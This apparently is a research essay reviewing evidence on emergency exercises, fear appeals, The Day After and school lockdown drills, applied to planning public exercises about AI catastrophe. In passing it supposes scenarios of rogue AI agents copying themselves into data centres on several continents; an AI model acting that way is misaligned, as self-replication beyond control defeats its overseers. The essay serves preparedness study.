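Democratic majority staff of the US Senate's homeland security committee wrote an account of what followed (HSGAC, 2022). In January 2020, the two HHS emergency funds were nearly empty, and one of them had received no new money since 1999. The White House did not ask Congress for more money until late February. The federal government signed no large contract for protective equipment until 21 March, and deliveries began in May. HHS was in charge at first, as planned. On 18 March, the president told FEMA, which had never led the response to an infectious disease, to take over the next day.

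Only some of this can fairly be blamed on neglect of the exercise. Mask factories couldn't be built between August and January, and HHS couldn't give itself money or legal powers. But several of the gaps were old. Participants in earlier parts of the series had also been confused about the Stafford Act, and the Senate staff found that reforms recommended after previous outbreaks were still not in place years later. HuffPost, relaying a New York Times report, said that the administration had done little about many of the exercise's lessons.

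Some gaps were also much easier to close than others. Government lawyers could have spent the autumn of 2019 working out whether the Stafford Act covered a pandemic, months before the president declared a nationwide emergency under it on 13 March 2020.

HHS had restricted the after-action report to people who needed to know and released it in full only in September 2020, after a freedom of information request. Earlier publication might have pressed Congress to refill the emergency funds, though there was so little time before the pandemic that it might have changed nothing.

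### Two months before the Manchester bombing

Manchester's hospitals had a better experience with exercises than its police did. The hospitals were working on a plan that told ambulance crews how many casualties each hospital could take, so that nobody would have to phone each hospital during an emergency. On 22 March 2017, 108 health workers, most of them commanders, discussed the plan in a tabletop exercise called Elsa. A week later, ambulance and hospital staff tried it in real time in Exercise Socrates, with 187 simulated casualties from a bombing and gun attack at Manchester airport. Ambulance and hospital staff used the plan when the Arena bomb went off in May, although it was still unfinished.

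Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to terrorist attacks in Britain in 2017, nearly all of them in Manchester, and interviewed 21. One responder kept space free in the operating theatres for head injuries, as the exercise had taught them to do, and believed that this saved lives. Interviewees also said that hospital staff had sorted out problems with blood supplies beforehand, and that they kept injured parents and children together, which nobody had considered before the exercises. One responder said that managers would not have used the new plan without the confidence they had gained from an exercise called Socrates.

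The survey results are less encouraging. The survey compared average ratings from 36 people who had taken part in a recent exercise with those from 50 who had not.

| What respondents rated | Exercised | Not exercised |
|---|---|---|
| Their own training | 3.61 | 3.06 |
| Their own response | 4.06 | 3.94 |
| Command, control and coordination | 4.33 | 4.30 |
| Communication inside the organisation | 3.86 | 4.00 |
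| Communication with outsiders | 3.42 | 3.64 |

Only the difference in training was statistically significant. Skryabina and colleagues made 18 such comparisons, so one could be significant by chance, but this difference remains significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. People who had taken part in exercises felt better prepared, but they did not rate the response itself any higher, and they rated communication slightly lower.

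The lack of a difference doesn't prove that the exercises failed. Several people said that colleagues who had taken part guided those who hadn't, so the exercises would have helped both groups and narrowed the gap. The sample was also small, and many respondents had years of experience. But the study does not provide the "strong objective evidence" of a better response that Skryabina and colleagues claim. The respondents were volunteers describing their own work, and nobody compared patients' outcomes with what would have happened without the exercises. Three of the researchers worked for the public health department that had delivered the exercises, although they were not on the delivery teams.

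The results are less encouraging for tabletops. Of the 28 respondents who had attended Socrates, the live exercise, 24 said that it had made a difference to their response. Five of the 13 who had attended Elsa, the tabletop, said the same of it, and three of those five had also been at Socrates. The groups are very small, and most respondents had hands-on jobs, while Elsa was mainly for commanders. Still, these results don't support the idea that a discussion can replace a live exercise.

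### How long the benefit lasts

The Elsa and Socrates exercises were held about two months before the Manchester attack, so the staff who attended still had the practice fresh in their minds. One responder panicked for the first couple of minutes, then found the card listing the tasks for their role and set up the control room. The responder wasn't sure it would have gone so well six months after the exercise. Skryabina and colleagues couldn't tell either, because both exercises were so recent.

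Organisations can keep a fix working by using it regularly. The Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service's *Statement from Chief Fire Officer Dave Russel on the Manchester Arena Inquiry* calls the service's response to the bombing "wholly inadequate and totally ineffective". Afterwards, the emergency services set up a shared radio channel, which their control rooms test three times a day, according to the fire service. Testing this often should reveal a fault in the channel within hours. The emergency services also opened a dedicated phone line to the Force Duty Officer and held an exercise without notice.

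AI incident plans may go out of date faster than hospital plans. A developer's emergency contacts can change jobs, and its models and monitoring tools may change several times in a year. CISA's 2024 exercises helped the agency and AI companies learn whom to call, but that knowledge becomes outdated when those people leave.

### Measuring performance instead of confidence

Most evaluations record how participants feel. On FEMA's standard feedback form, for example, participants mark whether they agree with general statements about the exercise and their own preparedness, according to *Creating a New Standard for Evaluating Tabletop Exercises* in Domestic Preparedness. The article, written by two people who work for a company that sells exercises, criticizes the industry's lack of a standard way to measure whether a tabletop works. The score it proposes also adds up participants' answers to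 agree-or-disagree questions, but gives some answers more weight.

*Impact of Emergency Preparedness Exercise on Performance* (Agboola, McCarthy and Biddinger, 2013) used objective measures to compare hospitals in a statewide tabletop exercise about hazardous materials. Hospitals that had done at least three exercises in the past three years did significantly better than the others. Size, teaching status, years of preparedness experience and the number of recent training courses made no difference. These measures are better evidence than feedback forms, but the test was itself a tabletop, so hospitals with more practice may only have been better at tabletops. Their managers may also have taken emergencies seriously, in which case their staff would have scored well without the earlier exercises.

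A study of cyber crisis exercises has a similar limit. In *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises*, Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues (2026) followed 23 teams, mostly of students, through simulated incidents that required them to trace suspicious network addresses, advise victims and write reports. The software recorded all the teams' actions and their emails to the simulated characters. From these records, a statistical model predicted fairly well which tasks a team would complete. When comparing a randomly chosen completed task with a randomly chosen failed one, it rated the completed task as more likely to succeed about 80 percent of the time.

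Borchers and colleagues also looked at whether a team's emails showed the kind of thinking the task required. For example, a team that needed to judge whether to notify the authorities might only ask for a log file. Each step of mismatch on a three-level scale cut the odds of success by about 35 percent, but mismatch explained very little of the variation in results. The researchers counted a missing email as the worst mismatch, so a team that ran out of time would look mismatched as well as unsuccessful. The study shows that software can record and score what players do in an exercise, which is more informative than asking whether they enjoyed it, but not that the successful teams would handle a real attack better.

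Reviews of the wider literature don't establish whether exercises improve the response to real emergencies. Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, reviewed 15 studies, ten of which evaluated a single exercise. Only six studies gave enough information to meet more than half of the reviewers' quality criteria. The review was about how to run exercises well and excluded studies that reported only results, so it can't show whether exercises work. But Chambers and colleagues describe the effect of exercises on real emergencies as an underdeveloped area of research. Ledbury and colleagues found no randomised trials among their 22 articles and judged the benefit in real events "almost impossible to quantify".

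### The risk of false confidence

Exercises could do harm if they reliably make people feel prepared but only sometimes make them better prepared. A minister may stop asking for money after a tabletop exercise that went smoothly, or a company may put off testing its shutdown procedure because everybody in the exercise agreed that it would work. Players can also rehearse the wrong response and remember it, which exercise designers call negative training.

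Crimson Contagion shows how easily officials can stay confident after an exercise reveals serious problems. The after-action report summarized gaps in authority, money and supplies, but in the message introducing it, the head of preparedness at HHS wrote that the commitment participants had shown "will translate into lives saved when we encounter a severe pandemic".

Defenders of exercises can answer that unrehearsed plans also create confidence, with even less reason. They can also point to the Manchester bombing, after which 86 percent of the staff who had exercised said that the response had exposed limitations in their organisation's plans, compared with 64 percent of those who had not. Staff who had exercised were also more likely to understand how the limitations would be addressed. The first difference only just reached statistical significance, and Skryabina and colleagues did not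 design the study to measure overconfidence. But if exercises made people overconfident in their plans, one would expect the staff who had exercised to be less likely to report limitations.

Confidence itself also helped that night, because it led managers to use an unfinished plan that was apparently better than the alternative. If the plan had been bad, the same confidence would have made things worse. Their confidence had some basis, because during Socrates hospitals had tried to handle the planned number of patients and found that they could. A group that has only agreed around a table that it would isolate a data centre has no such evidence. False confidence is therefore a more serious worry for tabletops than for live exercises, and more serious still for AI incidents, where few of the proposed measures have been tested at all.

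### What carries over to AI

The argument for applying this evidence to AI is that all emergencies require someone with the authority to act, agencies that can reach one another, and a shared account of what is happening. After their 31 tabletop exercises, Dausey and colleagues recommended designing exercises around recurring problems of this sort, such as unclear roles, rather than around particular scenarios.

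There is some support for this in the history of disasters. HSGAC investigated Hurricane Katrina in 2006 and blamed unheeded warnings, poor decisions around the time the storm struck, failed systems and weak leadership. Its staff later found the same four failures in the early response to COVID-19, although the two hazards are very different. The response to an AI catastrophe would probably suffer from them too. But the categories are very broad, and their recurrence doesn't show that practising for one hazard improves the response to another. None of the studies above tested that.

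Much of what helped in Manchester was specific to bombings. A few weeks earlier, staff had practised in the same hospitals with similar injuries and similar numbers of patients. An AI exercise is unlikely to match the real event so closely. Who is in charge may also differ from the exercise. Officials who had practised with HHS in charge ended up working for FEMA, and a US agency that rehearses its part in an AI response could find that the White House has chosen someone else to lead.

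A wrong scenario can also mislead people about which problem they will face. Federal pandemic plans concentrated on influenza, and in Crimson Contagion the government had effective antiviral drugs and a stockpiled vaccine whose first dose gave partial protection. It had neither for COVID-19. The Hugging Face incident would also have departed from a reasonable scenario, because the victim reacted before OpenAI knew that it was the attacker, whereas many people expect an AI developer to notice trouble first and warn others.

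An exercise's starting point matters as much as the hazard it simulates. The August 2019 functional exercise began 47 days after the first American case in its scenario, when HHS had already declared an emergency. The equivalent date for COVID-19 was 8 March 2020. By then the CDC had distributed faulty test kits, tested fewer than 1,200 people by the end of February, and missed at least half of the cases entering the country, according to the Senate staff. Officials could have performed perfectly in the exercise without practising early testing or case detection.

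AI exercises also tend to start late. Robot Insurgency and RAND Europe's FlowGPT exercise both open after attacks have begun, so players practise deciding what to do about an obvious emergency but not recognising one, which is the step that failed at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in. A scenario that began with one odd log entry would be less exciting to watch, but it would let players practise that step.

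## What watching a simulated catastrophe does to an audience

People who watch a public exercise get none of the practice that the players get. They get a kind of message that something terrible could happen, that these officials would handle it, and that perhaps viewers should do something too. Psychologists have studied frightening messages since the 1950s, mostly in campaigns about smoking, disease and road accidents. They call a message a fear appeal if it describes a danger in order to persuade people to follow a recommendation. A viewer who hears the opening briefing of Robot Insurgency may well react as she would to a fear appeal, even if the host has no wish to frighten anyone.

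Much less research deals with the audiences of simulated disasters. The most useful studies concern a television film about nuclear war from 1983.

### Threat first, then efficacy

*Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (Witte, 1992) set out the extended parallel process model, the best-known theory of how fear appeals work. In the model, a person first judges how bad a threat would be and how likely it is to happen to her. If it seems trivial or remote, she loses interest and the message has little effect. If it seems serious, she becomes frightened and then judges how effective the recommended action would be.

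When threat and efficacy are both high, a person deals with the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. When the threat is high but efficacy is low, they deal with their fear instead. They may avoid the subject, or decide that the risk is exaggerated or that whoever warned them is manipulating them. ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a short guide from an American research organisation, concludes that a frightening health message can backfire if it doesn't explain how to reduce the risk.

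Suppose one exercise shows card payments failing for three days and advises viewers to keep some cash at home. Another shows AI agents copying themselves into data centres on four continents and offers no advice. According to the model, the first audience will get some cash and the second will stop watching. A host who counted only complaints and distressed phone calls might think the second exercise had gone better.

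Early evidence fitted the model fairly well. Witte and Allen's *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) found that strong fear appeals changed behaviour most when they came with a strong efficacy message, and produced the most defensiveness when efficacy was low.

### What the experiments found

A larger review was more favourable to frightening messages. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples from 127 articles, with 27,372 participants. Each experiment compared the attitudes, intentions or behaviour of people who received a frightening message with those of people who received a less frightening one or none. On average, the frightening messages moved people in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, which is a small effect. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who received the frightening message ended up ahead of about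 61 percent of the comparison group, compared with 50 percent if the message had no effect.

| Type of message | Average effect | 95% confidence interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 | 248 |
| With an efficacy statement | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| Without an efficacy statement | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Recommends a one-time action | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
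| Recommends a repeated action | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
| Very frightening, compared with moderately frightening | −0.05 | −0.34 to 0.24 | 21 |

Fear appeals that assured people the recommended action would work, or that they could manage it, had about twice the effect of those that didn't. Appeals without this assurance still worked a little, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no condition that made fear appeals backfire.

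Results vary a lot around that average. In Wong and Cappella's experiment on smoking, a frightening message had no effect when it included little efficacy content and a large effect of 0.81 when it included more. Wurtele and Maddux found nearly the reverse in a study about exercise. Their frightening message had an effect of 1.42 with no efficacy statement and −0.11 when it added only that the women were able to exercise. Each comparison in the exercise study had 40 people, so chance may explain some of this difference.

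Some psychologists also think the review included too many weak studies. *Threatening communication*, an earlier paper by Peters, Ruiter and Kok, included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately and measured behaviour. In the six that qualified, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, which is closer to Witte's model.

For a loss-of-control exercise, this dispute matters less than the fact that all the fear appeals in these studies recommended an action. Even the messages without efficacy statements were about stopping smoking or getting a tetanus vaccine, and left out only the assurance that it would help. The experiments didn't test frightening viewers when there is nothing to recommend, so the host of an exercise that does this can't draw reassurance from the 0.21 in the table.

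Success in these experiments also means persuasion, so a message that got a smoker to quit would count as a success even if it kept her awake for a week. Only 71 of the 248 samples measured fear, usually just to check that the message was frightening, and in those the fear appeals raised it by a standard deviation. More than half of the samples consisted of university students. The intentions people report after reading a leaflet may also fade before they have a chance to act. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals improved attitudes and intentions, but only one of the studies measured behaviour. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to how many people got the vaccine.

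Two of the detailed results are relevant to writing a scenario. Very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones, so a host probably gains nothing by raising the death toll, although the confidence interval is wide enough to include a modest effect in either direction. People may also be easier to influence about a hazard they don't know. In a 1974 experiment, Smart and Fejer warned some people about marijuana and others about a drug that didn't exist. The marijuana warnings had almost no effect on intentions, while the warning about the invented drug had an effect of 1.66. The comparison makes the second warning look more effective than it was, because people can easily resolve never to take a drug they haven't heard of. Still, most people know more about earthquakes than about AI agents, so an AI exercise could shape their views more than an earthquake exercise would.

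### Anxiety and panic

Sociologists who study disasters have mostly found that panic is rare, although officials often give it as their reason for hesitating to alarm the public. Enrico Quarantelli, who began writing about the subject in the 1950s, argued that people flee in panic only when they believe that they are in immediate danger, that their way out may soon close, and that neither they nor anyone nearby can stop what is coming. In most disasters, people look for their relatives, help strangers and leave in reasonable order, even when they are terrified.

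Someone watching a livestream at home meets none of these conditions, provided she knows it is an exercise. She may feel sick with worry and sleep badly, which are real harms, but they don't endanger her neighbours.

In *Elites and Panic* (2008), Lee Clarke and Caron Chess argued that people in authority tend to fear public panic, can cause it, and sometimes panic themselves. Officials who expect panic have a reason to withhold information, which leaves the public less time to protect itself. The two Robot Insurgency groups that started with how to prevent panic behaved much as Clarke and Chess would expect.

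An exercise may still harm viewers. To find out whether it did, a host should ask them about their anxiety, sleep and sense of control some days later, rather than look for stampedes, which almost never happen.

### The Day After

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million people watched *The Day After*, a film on the American network ABC about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. The broadcast is the nearest thing to a natural experiment on how a simulated catastrophe affects its audience. The danger was real, much of the country watched at the same time, and a household could do very little to survive such a war. ABC had publicised the film for weeks, so researchers had time to question people beforehand.

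*War of the Worlds Revisited* (Daniel, Wolff and Smith, 1987) reports that before the film aired, the American Psychiatric Association, two associations of doctors who treat children, and ABC itself warned about its psychological effects, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency put on extra staff. *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012) recounts that members of Physicians for Social Responsibility, a group that campaigned against nuclear weapons, kept the next day free for patients. Supporters of the government's nuclear policy expected hysteria, and a conservative publisher said so in print. Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons expected the film to win them a mass following.

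Both predictions were wrong. Some viewers left the room during the attack scenes, and a ten-year-old girl who seemed to be watching without an adult phoned a Washington television station. But the hotlines for distraught viewers received few calls. "We anticipated a panic," one operator said. Another child asked when the scary part would start. A university poll found no change in support for a nuclear freeze after the film.

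Overpeck drew mostly on press reports and campaign records. A quiet hotline is good evidence against mass panic but weak evidence about anxiety, since most anxious people don't phone a stranger. The newspapers were biased toward distress, and many of their stories opened with distraught viewers even when the reporter had found as many calm ones.

Daniel and colleagues gave mood questionnaires to only 37 volunteers, immediately before and after the film. On a standard anxiety scale that runs from 20 to 80, the average rose from 40.9 to 54.7. Scores for depression and hostility also rose. Twenty-eight people became more anxious and four became less anxious. The researchers asked for a third set of answers 72 hours after the film, and 19 people replied. Their average anxiety score was 43.8 before the film, 55.5 just after it and 42.2 in the follow-up.

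Those 19 may not be representative, but if they are, the anxiety was considerable and lasted less than three days. The other 18 gave no reason for dropping out, and one man had left the study after writing "drained" on his form. Most of the volunteers came from a Unitarian church or a medical school, and 13 belonged to groups that raised awareness of nuclear war. The study had no comparison group.

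*The Day After* raised men's anxiety by 11 points, less than the roughly 14 points that a film about woodworking accidents had raised it on the same scale in an earlier study by other researchers. (The comparison can't be made for women, because Daniel and colleagues give two different figures for those who watched *The Day After*.) Daniel and colleagues suggest that a severed finger felt closer to viewers' lives than nuclear war, or that the war was so overwhelming that viewers shut it out. The nuclear group included only 13 men, so chance could also explain the difference. Still, the result fits the finding that adding more horror to a message gains nothing, and it suggests that the largest catastrophe may not be the most frightening to watch.

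Anxiety about *The Day After* itself may have been the wrong thing to measure. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards, and found changes that polls about nuclear policy had missed. People had nuclear war on their minds more, thought survival less likely and wanted it less. They had less faith that their own political actions could help prevent a war, and their feelings about it had become more passive, in a way the researchers called depressive. Yet more of them intended to take part in activities against nuclear war, especially those who had seen the film.

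These results only partly fit Witte's model, which predicts that lower efficacy should have led to avoidance. The passive feelings look like avoidance, but the stronger intention to act does not. Different people may account for the two results. People also fail to carry out many of their intentions.

Many of these changes also appeared in people who had not watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the publicity, which is plausible, but other news may have contributed, such as the Soviet Union's walkout from arms talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast. If the publicity was responsible, a public AI exercise could affect many more people than watched its livestream, and most of them would know about it only from headlines or clips.

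Viewers' existing opinions also shaped how they interpreted the film. A television programme interviewed two families who disagreed about nuclear weapons, and both were more convinced of what they already believed after watching the film. The wife in the family that favoured a strong arsenal called it psychological warfare meant to prepare Americans to disarm.

### How an exercise differs from a film

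A tabletop exercise would probably cause less immediate anxiety than *The Day After*, because it shows officials in a meeting room rather than burning farms and dying children. Daniel and colleagues thought the film's advance publicity and advertising breaks had helped by making it obvious that it was fiction, and a host can easily make it just as obvious that an exercise is fictional.

A public exercise, unlike *The Day After*, involves real officials. Viewers of the film could tell themselves that a screenwriter had made the government helpless. Viewers who watch an actual deputy secretary fail to find out who can order a utility's robots offline learn about a real weakness in their own government. They might equally be relieved to find that competent people have thought about the problem. Studies of the film can't show whether alarm or relief is more likely, because it showed its audience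 no effective responders.

### A public that is already worried

Americans were worried about nuclear war well before the film. In a poll from late 1981, three quarters expected one within a few years. The audience for an AI exercise would also bring existing worries. In a Pew Research Center survey from June 2025, half of American adults said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, up from 37 percent in 2021. Another 10 percent were more excited than concerned. Those concerns could be about anything from homework to lost jobs, so the survey doesn't show how many people fear a catastrophe.

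That fear reached a much larger audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic after four months and accused the leading AI developers of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone. He put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under human control. Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* that Coxon's post drew over 110 million views on X, and called the reaction an "online panic".

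Nothing in the article suggests panic in the sociologists' sense. People read posts, shared them and argued. The clearest effects were political. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes alarm in both parties within about a day. The Democratic senator Chris Murphy accused the companies of racing to build a "death machine", and the Republican Ted Cruz called the risks frightening and said that guardrails were needed. Bernie Sanders arranged a briefing for senators. The companies feared losing control of the politics before the election.

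Hubinger's statement was nearly a pure threat message. It described the worst possible outcome, gave it a high probability, and offered the reader nothing to do. Witte's model predicts suspicion and denial in such a case, and there was some suspicion. Many people took the post for fear-based marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. That may have been a defence against fear, or ordinary wariness about a company with a lot of money at stake. But senators who heard the same message called for action, which fits the model because senators can do something about AI.

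It is hard to say how the episode affected everyone else. View counts don't show how many people watched, or whether they stayed frightened or soon forgot about it. According to the second article, Americans were turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres well before Coxon resigned, so a poll taken after September would also have to separate the new fear from the existing resentment.

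### Experiments on AI catastrophe messages

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides better evidence of cause and effect. Critics of talk about extinction often say that it draws attention away from harms that AI already does, such as discrimination and misinformation. A public exercise about a catastrophe would face the same complaint. Hoes and Gilardi tested it in three online experiments with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a digital research initiative of Zurich's universities. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a source of present harm or a benefit, then asked what worried them.

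The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about present harms, which worried them more throughout. So concern about one AI risk doesn't seem to reduce concern about another, at least in one person over a few minutes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that the result doesn't show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. This reservation is fair, because a ministry that spends its exercise budget on rogue agents can't spend the same money on fraud.

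The experiments also show that a headline is enough to raise concern about catastrophic AI. A two-hour exercise might raise it further, or the extra detail might make the danger seem more manageable. Concern is also milder than anxiety, and a person can report in a survey that she is very concerned about extinction without feeling anxious in her daily life.

Others doubt that extinction is a useful subject for the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that years of warnings about it have not produced lasting public involvement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises when messages deal with closer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. The September alarm came ten months later and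 shows that an extinction warning can get enormous attention. But a few days of posts don't refute their argument, which is about sustained mobilisation.

Their point about death has mixed support. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested several predictions about fear appeals that mention death, and the data supported none of them. The point about personal connection seems sounder. In a 1965 experiment included in the same review, Powell described a threat to listeners' families, to the nation or to the listeners themselves. The threat to the family changed attitudes a good deal, with an effect size of 0.84, and the threat to the nation had no effect. The threat to the listeners themselves had a negative effect, which is harder to explain. Each comparison included fewer than 30 people.

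### What the viewer can do about it

The scenario strongly influences how an exercise is likely to affect its audience, because households can prepare for a payment or water outage but can do little to prepare for loss of control over AI itself.

An outage scenario has most of the features the research favours. Everyone uses water and money, so viewers will see that it could happen to them. The advice is simple, and most of it needs doing only once, such as filling some containers with water or putting a little cash in a drawer. One-time actions did about twice as well as repeated ones in the experiments. The objection is that such an exercise teaches people about outages and hardly anything about AI, since the same containers would help after a flood. That matters little to a household, but it matters more if the host also wants citizens to understand who would make decisions in an AI emergency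 and what people might lose as a result.

Useful advice can also do damage when too many people follow it at once. A viewer who watches the banks fail in an exercise may decide to take out her savings the next morning. This would be prudent if only she did it, but a million viewers doing the same could cause the shortage they feared. "Keep enough cash for a few days' food" is safer advice than "keep cash". Even so, a payments scenario is probably more likely to cause harmful behaviour than a loss-of-control scenario, because frightened people can act on it.

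The main thing an ordinary viewer can do about loss of control is act politically before it happens, by writing to her representative, joining a campaign or voting. The survey on *The Day After* suggests that some viewers would at least intend to do so, even if they felt more helpless than before. A campaign group would welcome that result, but a government agency might not, because an official exercise that frightens citizens into supporting one side of a policy dispute is hard to tell from propaganda, and people on the other side would call it that.

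A host could try to avoid the problem by inventing a protective action. American officials did this before *The Day After* aired. Thomas K. Jones, a deputy undersecretary of defence, said that people could survive a nuclear war in ditches covered with doors and earth, and that everyone would make it "if there are enough shovels to go around". The remark became infamous, and Overpeck reads the film as an effective answer to it. An efficacy message has to be true, or at least believable, and the audience could imagine how little a ditch would protect them.

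Combining the two scenarios may only partly solve the problem. In a combined exercise, rogue agents would disrupt the water supply, officials would deal with the agents, and the public would hear about storing water. In the experiments, the advice addressed the danger in the message, as when a warning about tetanus recommended the tetanus vaccine. Stored water helps when the taps run dry but does nothing about the agents. A viewer mainly worried about her taps would probably find the advice useful, while one worried about the agents might hear it much as people in 1983 heard the advice about shovels.

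## What drills do to the people who take part

People in a drill carry out the protective action themselves, so they may learn more than the audience of an exercise and may also be more frightened. Researchers have studied both effects most closely in American schools, most of which now rehearse for a gunman in the building. Earthquake drills are a calmer case, and the nuclear civil defence exercises of the 1950s met open resistance. In all three, an authority asked ordinary people to act out their part in a disaster, though none closely resembles a tabletop exercise about AI.

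### Lockdowns and simulated gunmen

The term "active shooter drill" covers very different activities. In a lockdown drill, a class locks the door, turns off the lights, moves out of sight and doesn't answer if anyone knocks. In a full simulation, actors may fire blanks. *School Active Shooter Drills* (2025) reviews about two dozen studies of how drills affect students and staff. Congress requested the review from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The review does not assess whether drills save lives, which is very hard to measure because school shootings are so rare and differ in so many ways.

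Children learn lockdown procedures, but it takes several attempts. At a Texas elementary school, 32 kindergartners who could complete none of the steps beforehand got about 80 percent of them right after five to seven training sessions. A team including Schildkraut and Nickerson, who have run much of the research on lockdown drills, checked whole classrooms in a large New York school district over four years. Before any training, 28 percent of classrooms did all four steps correctly. That rose to 54 percent in the first drill after training and 81 percent in the fourth, then levelled off, with about one classroom in five still making a mistake after four years.

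Instruction may matter more than the drill itself. In another study by the same team, an ordinary drill did not change whether students said they knew what to do, but a training session followed by a second drill did. In a national survey of 1,020 teachers, about half of those who had taken part in drills felt better prepared, and the other half felt neither more nor less prepared.

The effect on fear is much less clear. The only randomised experiment, by Zhe and Nickerson in 2007, involved 74 children aged roughly nine to 12. Those who received half an hour of training and a single drill knew the procedure better than the others and were no more anxious. But the experiment was so small that it would probably have missed any difference in anxiety below about two thirds of a standard deviation. That threshold is more than twice the average effect of the fear appeals that Tannenbaum and colleagues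 reviewed.

Schildkraut and Nickerson's own surveys are far larger, and their results conflict. *Effects of Lockdown Drills on Students’ Fear, Perceived Risk* (2022) surveyed more than 10,000 students before any drill, after a first one, and again after training and a second one. Students became less afraid of being harmed and thought a shooting less likely. Yet they also felt less safe at school, and reported staying at home or avoiding classes out of fear more often, according to the National Academies. In a study of about 300 high school students, fear did not change after a drill, but students thought they were more likely to become victims. At a rural high school, students were slightly less anxious straight after a lockdown drill than a week earlier, perhaps partly because they were relieved it was over.

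The surveys were anonymous, so the researchers couldn't compare each student's answers before and after. Different students filled in the forms each time, which may explain some of the apparent changes. This team, which worked mostly in central New York, also produced more than a third of all the studies.

The team has described its results more favourably than the National Academies do. In an article for NASSP, the American association of secondary school principals, it wrote that exposure to violence made students see their school as unsafe and that drills helped to counter this. In what appears to be the same study, of 8,627 students, the link between exposure to violence and feeling unsafe weakened after the drills, but students felt less safe on average. The link would also weaken if students who had seen little violence came to feel nearly as unsafe as those who had seen a lot, so the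 result is not good evidence that drills reassured anyone.

School staff seem to react more mildly. *Fear, Risk, and the Drill*, based on 3,000 staff surveys from three periods, links repeated drills and training to less fear after controlling for exposure to violence. In the national teacher survey, 69 percent said drills made no difference to how safe they felt, 20 percent said drills made them feel safer, and 12 percent said drills made them feel less safe.

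### The social media study

The most alarming numbers come from a 2021 study by ElSherief and colleagues, who analyzed social media posts instead of asking people how they felt. Volunteers from a group that campaigns against gun violence supplied the dates of drills at their schools. The researchers then collected 27.8 million Twitter and Reddit posts they could link to 114 of these schools in 33 states, from the 90 days before and after each drill. They scored the posts with software trained to distinguish messages in Reddit's anxiety, stress and depression forums from other messages.

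After the drills, the share of posts that the software classed as stressed or anxious rose from 28 to 40 percent, an increase of 42 percent. The share it classed as depressed rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent, an increase of 39 percent. Both increases lasted the full 90 days. In a comparison set of 27 million tweets from outside the school districts, stress and anxiety hardly changed. When the researchers left out states where a mass shooting had occurred, the increase in stress and anxiety fell to 30 percent.

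The comparison set and the long follow-up are strengths, and no other study in the National Academies' review tried to measure reactions over months. But drills probably did not cause changes of this size. The posts came from about 542,000 people, or nearly 4,800 for each school. These people had followed a school's account, lived in its district or used a local Reddit forum, and many may not have known that a drill had happened. If only students, staff and parents reacted, their distress would have had to increase enormously to raise the figure for the whole group by 42 percent.

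The use of work-related words also more than doubled after the drills. ElSherief and colleagues saw this as part of a growing sense of solidarity and engagement. A shift that large may instead mean that the mix of people or topics in the sample had changed, which could also have affected the anxiety scores.

The National Academies point to other weaknesses. Schools known to campaigners may have had unusually troubled drills or unusually vocal communities, and the study covered a period of high activism after the 2018 shooting in Parkland, Florida. Nobody recorded in detail what happened in each drill. Everytown for Gun Safety, a campaign group, funded the research. The study is a good reason to follow participants for longer than an afternoon, but its percentages are a poor estimate of how much harm a drill does.

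### Surprise, realism and debriefing

The National Academies put the share of students who react badly at between 10 and 65 percent. The range is wide partly because it mixes different kinds of drill. The low figure matches a survey of about 1,250 students in one Midwestern district, whose teachers had led discussions of what to do if a dangerous person entered the school. Ten percent reported more negative feelings afterward, and 85 percent reported no change or more positive ones. The high figure matches a national text-message poll of 815 people aged 14 to 24, in which half recalled that drills had made them feel scared or unsafe and another 15 percent mentioned feelings such as sadness or helplessness.

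A classroom discussion is the closest activity in this research to a tabletop exercise, so the 10 percent is encouraging for anyone planning one. But the two groups also answered different kinds of question. The students in the Midwest chose from fixed answers soon after their lessons, while the text-message poll invited people to describe drills that some had done years before. People in this research tend to report more distress when asked open questions, whatever kind of drill they did, and bad experiences are easier to remember.

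Surprise probably makes drills worse. In a survey of 108 young people at a Midwestern emergency department, those who felt anxious about drills were more likely to have been in one without knowing it was a drill. People interviewed in several studies describe the same problem. Children who can't tell whether the danger is real feel the fear that comes with a real attack, much as people in Hawaii did during the 2018 false missile alert.

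Deception also makes later announcements less believable. One kindergartner hid from a stranger outside her classroom who turned out to be the principal in a wig. A fifth-grader told a reporter that the school usually announced drills over the loudspeaker, but that "they might be lying just to make sure you're not going to panic". Advance notice is much less useful if participants doubt it.

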